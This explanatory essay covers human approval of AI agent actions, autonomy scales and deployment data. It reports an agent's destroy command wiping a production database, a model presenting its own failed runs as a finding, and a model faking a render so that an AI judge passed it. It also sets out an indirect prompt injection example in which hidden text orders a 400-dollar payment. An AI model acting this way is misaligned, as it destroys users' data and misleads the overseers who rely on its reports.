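# Human approval of AI actions, and where AI already decides alone

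## What does it mean for a person to approve each action?

Human approval of AI actions means that software proposes a step, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and a person must accept it before it takes effect. Approval matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to run code, send messages, fill in web forms and make payments. Each use of a tool, such as a single command or a single request to another program, is a tool call. A wrong tool call can do harm immediately, for example by spending money, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

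The strictest arrangement is per-action approval, in which the system cannot carry out an action until a person accepts that particular action. A manager who tells an agent in the morning to deal with the day's complaints has given it a job but has not approved the refund it pays out at noon.

In a refund of that kind, a customer might say that a 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked and ask for the money back. The shop employs a support worker and runs an agent that can read the complaint, look up the order, read the refund policy and send money through the payment system.

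### Where a person can step in

If the worker wants only advice, the agent tells her that the order qualifies, and she makes the payment herself. With per-action approval, the agent prepares the payment and the software sends it once she accepts. In both cases, no payment goes out while she is at lunch. With live monitoring, the agent pays unless she steps in, so the customer gets the 40 dollars even if the worker is at lunch.

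Review afterwards comes too late to stop the refund, but an auditor can try to recover the money or tighten the policy for future customers. An appeal also comes after the decision, but the person affected has to start it. If the agent refuses a refund, the customer has to ask for a human to look again. Appeals therefore mostly catch wrong refusals, because customers with a good claim will complain about a refusal but hardly anyone reports being paid by mistake.

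A British code of practice for autonomous vessels, reproduced in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), makes nearly the same distinctions. A "directed" vessel acts only on a command or with permission. A "delegated" vessel reports what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. A "monitored" vessel acts and then reports. In the refund example, a delegated system would notify the support worker that the refund will go out in ten minutes and provide a button to cancel it.

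### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject describes human involvement in terms of a "loop". A person is "in the loop" if they take part in a decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and it acts unless they step in. If nobody does either, the human is "out of the loop" or "off the loop".

Scharre and Horowitz give similar definitions in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), except that they reserve "out of the loop" for machines that people cannot interfere with. That definition is too strict for ordinary business software. The shop's agent may have an off switch, but no one will press it at three in the morning if no one is on shift. A more useful category is the fully autonomous decision, which takes effect without a person approving it or watching it live, even though people set the rules and may review it later.

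*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to supply feedback for further training. The user of an AI agent now does all of this while also trying to get work done. For example, a support worker who has to check a refund also wants to finish dealing with the complaint.

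Legal scholars use the phrase more broadly still. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to anyone involved in one particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. Their examples include a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool and a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through. Neither is approving an action the machine has proposed, so per-action approval is only one way of being in the loop. If the worker tells the agent that this customer would rather have the money than a new kettle, she has taken part in the decision, even if she never sees the payment.

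Crootof and colleagues also don't require the person to be good at approving actions. A worker who clicks "accept" on every refund without reading it still counts as in the loop. Some laws and other definitions, including some that members of the group used in earlier work, require meaningful involvement. But the weaker definition is useful in practice because it leaves open whether approval catches errors, which can then be settled by observation.

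### Autonomy belongs to a decision

Whether the shop's agent is autonomous depends on the decision in question. It looks up the order without asking anyone, but it stops before sending money.

Scharre and Horowitz call it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. The passenger in a self-driving car, for example, still picks the destination. How much the autonomy matters also depends on the task. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a land mine, which both use very simple mechanical switches and leave the human out of the loop once someone has activated them.

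Crootof and colleagues also give the example of a lift. If the task is to move the cabin to a chosen floor, the machine now does it alone, without the lift operator who used to be in the loop. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. A company can therefore put a human into the loop, or take one out, just by describing the task differently.

Products on sale mix the arrangements. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents and found that some of the web-browsing agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. A single chat product can leave every step to the user in ordinary conversation but run a long research task with little or no user involvement. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval of actions by default, but agents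 that start automatically, for instance when a database record changes, can run in the background without it.

Much of the disagreement about how autonomous today's agents are comes from not specifying what they do without approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some commercial agents at the top of a five-level scale of autonomy. Both can be right, because no product sets all its own goals and runs entirely by itself, but several carry out particular tasks from start to finish without anyone approving a step.

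In *The End of the Loop*, which is about American defence policy, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the idea of a loop helps with simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. That seems right about whole systems but too pessimistic about single decisions. For example, a person either approved a refund before the money left the account or did not.

### One refund under five roles

The five-level scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Others have since adopted it, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy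 if it must consult its user before each action. Their example of a limited agent with high autonomy has only a calculator and does sums in the background all day without supervision.

Scales of this kind go back to a study of undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which set out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that does everything and ignores the human. At the fifth level, per-action approval, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto, and at the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage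 can have its own level. When the shop uses per-action approval, the agent gathers and analyses the information and carries out the action, but the worker still makes the choice.

Feng and colleagues name each level after the role left to the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task. In this example, the user is the support worker. The model, the tools and the complaint stay the same at every level, and only the design changes.

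At level 1 the worker is an operator who runs the case. She opens the complaint, has the agent find the order and perhaps draft a reply, and decides what to do. The agent may suggest a refund, but it does nothing until she calls on it or approves the suggestion.

At level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent checks the delivery record while she examines the customer's photograph of the kettle. Both add to a shared case file, and either can issue the refund.

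A consultant, at level 3, mostly answers questions. The agent plans and runs the case, and sends her a question when her knowledge would help, such as whether the shop prefers to replace this model. She can comment and request changes, but she may not be able to take control herself.

At level 4, as an approver, she hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs her consent. If the shop requires a person's consent for any refund above 25 dollars, the agent decides on the 40 dollar refund, prepares it and waits for her to approve or reject it.

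The observer at level 5 has a log to read. The agent works out what to do, pays and closes the case.

| Worker's role | How she can stop the refund | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Give no instruction to pay, or reject the agent's suggestion | Before anything happens; the agent cannot pay without her |
| Collaborator | Take over the case or change the agent's work | At any point until the payment goes out |
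| Consultant | Pause the agent or request a different outcome | Until the payment goes out, though the agent need not wait for her final word |
| Approver | Answer no | When the request reaches her, which happens only above the shop's limit |
| Observer | Use the emergency switch, which shuts off all the agent's activity | Before the payment, if she happens to be watching |

The customer has none of these controls and can only appeal.

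A level 4 agent rarely asks for approval, so its "approver" does not approve every action. That happens at level 1, where the agent needs an instruction or an approval before it acts. If the shop raises its approval limit from 25 dollars to 50, the level 4 agent issues the same refund without asking. Unless somebody is watching, that decision is fully autonomous, although the worker is still officially the approver. If the shop has set no limit, the agent has to identify the consequential actions itself, which Feng and colleagues list among their open problems.

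Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so a supervising program might be what accepts the refund. That is an automated check, meaning software that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a human approver. However well or badly it works, no person has approved the refund.

The labels also conflict with those of other scales. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* covers, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI. Its AI consultant takes on a substantial role only when a human calls on it, whereas at Feng's level 3 the human gives the advice.

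### Automation, AI and the people who set the rules

Whether a machine decides alone doesn't depend on whether it uses AI. A programmer could write a rule to pay any refund under 50 dollars that the customer requests within 30 days of delivery, and the shop's computer would decide refunds alone without AI. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, might instead estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent, and the worker would decide whether to pay.

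Scharre and Horowitz note that people use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for increasing degrees of complexity, without clear boundaries. They class self-driving cars as "automated". The National Academies use "automated" for systems that follow rigid rules and "autonomous" for those that can form several courses of action and choose one. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask separately how the machine arrives at its output and what a person has to do before that output takes effect.

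Even when a machine decides alone, people have helped shape the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that humans design the system, select its training data, pose the question it answers and evaluate the results. People at the shop wrote the refund policy and picked the limit. Staufer and colleagues describe the same pattern in business software, where staff manually configure the events that start an agent, the actions it can take and its guardrails. Some of these agents then run with no human involvement during the task.

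Singapore's government bases its advice on this division of labour. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the media and technology regulator IMDA, states that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the January 2026 announcement from the ministry, MDDI, says organisations should instead limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and require human approval at significant checkpoints.

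Setting a limit in advance is a different kind of control from approving each action. A manager who sets a 50-dollar limit on refunds decides thousands of cases at once without seeing any of them, while a worker who approves refunds one at a time might notice that a customer has already reported four cracked kettles this month.

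## How much deployed AI waits for a person?

According to surveys from 2024 to 2026, most AI applications involve a person at some point, but far fewer stop for approval before every action.

How much rarer it is depends on whether the researchers counted products, use cases, tool calls or decisions, and an arrangement can be typical by one count and unusual by another. A company that sells the same agent to a thousand shops has one product, but each shop may have several use cases for it, such as refunds and stock orders. One refund may take four tool calls, to look up the order, read the policy, check the photograph and send the money, but the customer cares about only one decision.

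### Approval settings in 30 products

Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of the 30 agents in their index. In three developer tools, the user must explicitly confirm sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask for confirmation only at steps such as logins and payments. Six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, can run agents on automatic triggers with nobody involved. For two of those six, IBM watsonx and n8n, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent.

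The chat assistants Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out a set of actions and then wait for the user's next message, so the user can object regularly, but only after each set has run. Five products, including ChatGPT's agent, offer a "watch mode" in which the user can follow critical actions live. Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, which both operate web pages, don't let the user take part until the task ends.

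So only a few of the 30 products come close to requiring approval for each action. But the index can't show what most AI applications do, because it includes only agents that can do most of a task by themselves, which excludes simpler tools that only give advice. Staufer and colleagues also left out specialist agents, such as those that only write code, and did not test whether each product behaves as its documentation describes. Each product counts once, regardless of how many users it has or which settings they choose.

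### Steps between one check and the next

Organisations that build their own agents tend to keep them on short tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were already in production or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agents take before a human intervenes, 68% said ten at most, and 47% said fewer than five.

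That is fairly close supervision, but a person isn't approving each action. An agent that takes four steps before anyone intervenes could complete the whole refund. The figures also don't show what the person then does, which could be approving a payment, answering a question or reading finished work.

The interviews show the variety in more detail. In one company, engineers carry out the repairs that an agent recommends. Another company's agent can only write bug reports and cannot change the live system. An agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in a fixed sequence, completing each step on its own. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance, mostly for reliability. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it kept that agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes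 do no outside harm.

Fifteen of these 20 systems can work in the background without anyone waiting for them, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. A person may well read the overnight results in the morning, but nobody accepts each step during the night.

Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of deployed systems rely on human evaluation, though this is based on only 31 answers, about 23 of which reported it. Evaluation here means that experts, operators or users check whether the agent's output is correct. The interviewed teams did this during development as well as in live use, so the figure is not a rate of approval. A shop that had its staff grade 200 trial refunds before launch could count towards the 74%, even if the finished agent paid every refund alone.

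Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through events at Berkeley, online groups and their own professional networks, so the sample of companies is not random. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The finding that developers deliberately limit their agents is more reliable because it appears in both the interviews and the survey.

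Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a much larger sample because its customers' agents send their requests through its systems. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the service other companies use to build on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

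Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so a Claude model assigned these labels. In tests on material the staff could check, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a message from a member of the public can look like human involvement when the agent is only moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. The labels can also miss human involvement, because a customer's own software may ask a person to review an action where Anthropic cannot see it.

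"Involved in some way" is also a much looser standard than approval. A manager who told an agent to handle the day's complaints might count as involved in a refund she never saw.

Sampling by tool call gives long jobs extra weight. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to repair a program and the shop's agent makes four to pay a refund, a sampled call is fifty times as likely to come from the repair as from the refund. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Hard jobs usually take more calls, so a count of jobs might show more human involvement than a count of calls.

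Approval matters most for irreversible calls, which make up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 of roughly a million. A company that required approval only for those would leave more than 99% of calls unapproved, yet a person would still look at every action it could not undo. So a low rate of approval does not by itself mean weak control. But the overall percentages don't show how many of the 8,000 calls had a person involved, and some of the calls may not have been real. For instance, Anthropic could not tell whether Claude's financial trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The data also cover only Anthropic's customers, who may differ from those of other providers.

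### Do users hold agents back?

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. At the time, the default settings required the user to approve each action, though coding products have been moving away from this since August 2026. Users could switch the approvals off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

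The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Many experienced users had in effect moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and could step in. A count of products would list Claude Code in this period as requiring approval, although a large minority of its experienced users' sessions ran without it.

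Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that people were giving more freedom to models that could already have used it. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and what they exercise in practice a "deployment overhang".

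METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The gap between that figure and a 45-minute turn is some evidence for an overhang, but Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. A model may work much faster than a person, so 45 minutes of its work could cover several hours of a person's. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to let an agent handle a customer's money unsupervised.

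The data from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, improved models could explain both changes without any overhang.

Pan and colleagues found that developers' research prototypes ran for substantially more steps before a human intervened than systems in production or on trial did, which suggests that organisations cut back an agent's freedom before they rely on it. People therefore probably grant less autonomy than some models could use, but nobody has measured the gap well. The gap must also vary by task, because a programmer can run the tests and undo a bad edit, whereas an error in a medical or legal document may take an expert to find.

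### Why business surveys range from 2% to 93%

Surveys of companies give an even wider range of answers. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator, jointly survey AI use in finance. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of their third survey, which 118 firms answered. About 100 firms completed the 2026 edition, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

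Three others asked different questions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), classified 143 vendors that sell AI to the financial industry. Roy (2026) presents survey results from 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published figures on agents in finance, which the trade news site CIO Dive reported.

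| Source | Unit | What counts as autonomous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI use cases in UK finance | Fully autonomous decision-making | 2% |
| 2026 edition, in 凤凰网 | UK financial firms | A high degree of autonomy for agents | 2% |
| Roy | Organisations | A decision system that runs with minimal or no routine human involvement | 22% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | AI vendors | A fully autonomous product among those on offer | 24% |
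| Cloud Security Alliance, in CIO Dive | Financial firms that have deployed agents | Agents with autonomy, of whatever degree | 93% |

Both British figures are 2%, but the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in between. In 2024, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their use cases. They described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but is designed for human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. The 2026 sample had about 100 firms, so 2% is roughly two of them.

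*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in October that 86% of surveyed firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within the next year. Participation was voluntary and the survey was open until 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms described their own systems.

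The Cloud Security Alliance's 93% also concerns financial firms, and its report appeared only a few months before the British results. Much of the difference probably comes from how much autonomy an AI needed to be counted. A bank whose agent can look up account records on its own but cannot move money could truthfully answer that the agent has autonomy, but not a high degree of it.

The Cambridge researchers classified each vendor by its most autonomous product, so a vendor with one fully autonomous product would count as fully autonomous even if all its others waited for approval. The largest group, 29%, offered at most products that act with human approval. Another 21% offered only recommendations, and 26% offered products that act while a person can intervene. Among vendors that specialise in finance, 60% offered products that are fully autonomous or that a person only monitors, compared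 with 44% of general-purpose vendors.

These results describe what a customer could buy, because a bank may choose a product that can act alone and still turn on human approval. The vendors volunteered for the survey between October 2025 and January 2026 and assessed their own products. Even so, half of them already sold a product that can act without waiting for a person.

Roy's 22% refers to "decision optimization", in which mathematical models choose the best action within limits such as a budget. An organisation counts towards that figure if at least one such system runs with little or no routine human involvement. Overall, 46% of organisations use AI for decision optimisation in some form, most commonly to inform decisions that people still make.

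In the same survey, 36% of enterprises automate financial transactions from end to end, which is more than the 22% that have any fully automated system. The two questions must have used different groups of organisations or different definitions, so the 22% is not a reliable upper limit on how many companies let a machine decide something alone.

### Counting decisions

None of these studies counted decisions across a whole business. Such a count would probably show machines making a much larger share of decisions, because companies tend to automate the ones they make most often. Roy describes the decisions that are safe to automate as simple, repetitive, low-risk and high-volume, such as approving expense claims below a certain amount. Companies can usually correct mistakes in these decisions by issuing a refund or reassigning the work. The Cambridge vendors that offer autonomous operation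 are largely the ones whose products detect events such as fraud or optimise towards a goal, where decisions come too fast for manual review.

Suppose a retailer has ten AI applications. Nine of them handle 50 actions a day each, and a person approves every action. The tenth screens 20,000 card payments a day for fraud and accepts or blocks each one without human approval. A survey of applications would find per-action approval in 90% of cases, but people would approve only 450 of the day's 20,450 decisions, or about 2%. If the fraud system screened only 2,000 payments a day, it would still make 82% of the decisions.

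The calculation counts all decisions equally, but some matter more than others. One of the 450 approved actions might be a supply contract worth more than all the card payments that day. In the 2024 British survey, firms rated 62% of their AI use cases as having low importance to the business and 16% as having high importance. Roy thinks strategic decisions, and those that affect a person's rights, livelihood or health, are poor candidates for full automation. If companies follow that advice, people will make a larger share of the important decisions than of all decisions. But a single high-volume application can be enough for AI to make most of the decisions, even if people approve everything else.

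## Why do developers and users keep the approval step?

People still review some of an agent's actions because agents make mistakes, and a person can sometimes stop one before it does damage. Companies are also generally legally responsible for what their software does. Both reasons matter more for some actions than others, so a shop might sensibly require approval for large payments but let the agent issue small refunds on its own.

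### Small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the result of one step doesn't change the odds for the others. Its chance of finishing without an error is about 96% for the four steps of the kettle refund (0.99⁴), but only about 60% for a 50-step task (0.99⁵⁰). If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance on the 50-step task would be about 95%.

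Signal65, an industry analyst firm, makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1. In IT support, the model gets 98.6% of individual jobs right but completes only about 90% of workflows that chain five steps together. Five steps at 98.6% each would give 93%, and the rest of the drop comes from the extra steps in which the model retrieves information.

Real steps are rarely independent, partly because errors often share a cause. If an agent misreads the refund policy in one job out of 100 and gets every step of that job wrong, its reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of its jobs come out right, however long they are. Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If a coding agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but finds and fixes four out of five by running tests, only 0.2% of steps leave an error, and a 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

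Other kinds of dependence make things worse. If an agent becomes less accurate as a job goes on and it has more to keep track of, the true figure could be well under 60%. Mitchell and colleagues also describe agents that invent a tool, or misreport what a real one returned, and the mistake then affects the rest of the plan. These later effects don't change the chance of a flawless run, because the run had already failed at the first error, but they can make the failure much worse.

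The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had more errors on complex tasks, especially those that combined different types of data. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents were no less successful on freelance projects that took human professionals longer. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Human hours are only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes, so these results don't refute the arithmetic, but they do mean that the 60% figure is an illustration and not a forecast for any particular agent.

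Checking partway through a task limits how much work an error can spoil. Suppose the steps in the earlier 50-step task are independent and the reviewer spots every error. If she checks only at the end and has the agent redo the whole task whenever she finds an error, the agent needs about 83 steps on average to produce a clean result. If she checks after every ten steps, the agent redoes only those ten when there is an error, and the average falls to about 55. This is a good reason to keep an agent on short stretches of work, as most of the teams in Pan's survey did, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

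### How often agents fail at real work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design. The 240 projects are worth 144,000 dollars in total, an average of 600 dollars each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

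When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The next-best models listed, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that this gain alone showed the new model could do tasks that were previously impossible.

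Even so, the best model falls short on almost three projects in five. A shop's refund agent should fail less often, because its job is far simpler than redesigning a bathroom. The index can also overstate what agents can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job.

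The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing a whole job by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

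The 82% score is the share of requirements that the work met, and work can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an October round with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

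Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from that round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. Approval will probably disappear from many offices in the same way, one task at a time, as people notice that they no longer send anything back.

### Work that is hard to check

Software could take over much of the checking if it could tell good work from bad, as it often can in programming. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, immediately rejects many faulty programs, and tests catch others. But the AI insurance agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews get feedback late, after money has been lost or a patient's approval delayed. An expert who reads the application beforehand may spot a missing diagnosis that no automatic test would find for weeks.

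Using a second AI as the checker helps only to a limited extent. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. The judge was then far too generous to two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while humans passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D bathroom model, which was actually crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to discover this, and agents are still bad at that kind of work.

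The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for deciding which work most needs a person's attention. All the interviewed teams in Pan's study that used an AI judge paired it with human review, and some already divided the work this way, sending experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

Thorough testing before launch would also reduce the need for approval. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that most companies can't afford to test long sequences of actions. They conclude that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it works. That is a good argument for some check, but a weaker one for a human check, because slow feedback makes it hard for people to improve too. For example, a clerk who never learns which insurance claims went wrong has little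 chance to get better at spotting them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A mistake in a draft takes a few minutes to fix, but a command that wrongly deletes a database can destroy years of work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026).

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had Claude Code run the commands. He put the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform to save a little money each month, although Claude had recommended keeping them apart. He managed both with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records everything it has created in a state file.

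Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing equipment, Terraform began to create duplicates. He noticed, stopped it and asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the files over from the old computer, including the state file.

The agent then proposed to clean up with Terraform's "destroy" command, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them neatly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. But the agent had already replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The command deleted the platform, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

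AWS staff found a surviving copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account, and they restored the data after about a day. He now pays for a higher level of support, which is why the title mentions 10%.

A person considered the destructive command and let it through. It made sense for dealing with the duplicates, but he needed a list of what it would delete to see the danger. Terraform can produce that list on request. When an approval request shows only the command, the reviewer has to guess what it will do.

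To prevent a repeat, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform could not delete. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs anything destructive himself. Several of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoid the danger earlier by giving the agent read-only access or testing its changes in an isolated copy of the system. These limits work even when nobody is watching, but a read-only agent can't do tasks that require changes, such as issuing a refund.

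### Instructions hidden in outside text

An attacker can also make an agent go wrong. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text, and they have no reliable way to separate the two. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that an attacker could take control of an AI assistant by planting instructions in a web page it read, a technique usually called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

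In the shop, an attacker might send a complaint about a kettle and add a note below it, in white letters on a white background, that the refund policy has changed and the agent should send 400 dollars to a new account. The support worker doesn't see the note, but if the shop requires approval, she sees a request to pay 400 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle.

Error rates from ordinary testing are a poor guide to this risk, because accidental errors happen at a roughly stable rate, while an attacker who finds a message that works can send it a thousand times in one night. Approval helps because a person judges the proposed payment instead of following instructions in the message. It helps much less if the agent also writes the explanation the person relies on, since the attacker can influence that too.

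### When approval is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance a proposed action is wrong and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Let *d* be the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay.

Without approval, the expected loss on each action is *p* × *L*. With approval, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but each action now also costs *c*. Approval therefore pays when

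*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

In an example with invented numbers, an agent handles 50-dollar refunds and 50,000-dollar transfers. It gets 1% of each wrong, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. Checking a refund takes two minutes of a worker's time at 30 dollars an hour, which costs 1 dollar. Checking a transfer takes 20 minutes at 60 dollars an hour, which costs 20 dollars. The example leaves out any cost of delay.

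| Action | Share of errors caught (*d*) | Expected saving (*p* × *L* × *d*) | Cost of review (*c*) | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-dollar refund | 50% | 0.25 dollars | 1 dollar | No |
| 50-dollar refund | 100% | 0.50 dollars | 1 dollar | No |
| 50,000-dollar transfer | 50% | 250 dollars | 20 dollars | Yes |
| 50,000-dollar transfer | 10% | 50 dollars | 20 dollars | Yes |

A reviewer isn't worth paying for on the refund even if she catches every error, but on the transfer she covers her cost by catching just 4% of them. So evidence that people are bad at catching errors doesn't by itself show that a company should drop approval for very large payments. It would show that if *d* were close to zero, or if a better check were available for the same money.

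The rule also explains why irreversible actions get special treatment, since *L* should include only what the company can't get back. If the bank could recover 90% of a mistaken transfer, *L* would drop from 50,000 dollars to 5,000, and a reviewer who caught 10% of errors would save only 5 dollars per transfer, less than she costs.

Delay adds little to *c* in many current uses. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. When a task isn't urgent, there is usually time for a person to review it.

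Some of the rule's inputs are less stable than they look. *c* should include the cost of any good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks. Her *d* may fall if the company sends her hundreds of requests a day, so adding approval to the small refunds could make her worse at checking the large transfers. *p* is an average, so a company that can pick out the riskiest 5% of refunds, such as those from customers who have already claimed four times this month, may find that approval is worth the cost for those refunds but not for the rest.

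### Who pays for a mistake

The rule assumes that whoever decides on approval also bears the loss. If the shop's agent charges a customer twice and the customer has no remedy, the shop has little financial reason to check. Liability law can make the shop bear that loss.

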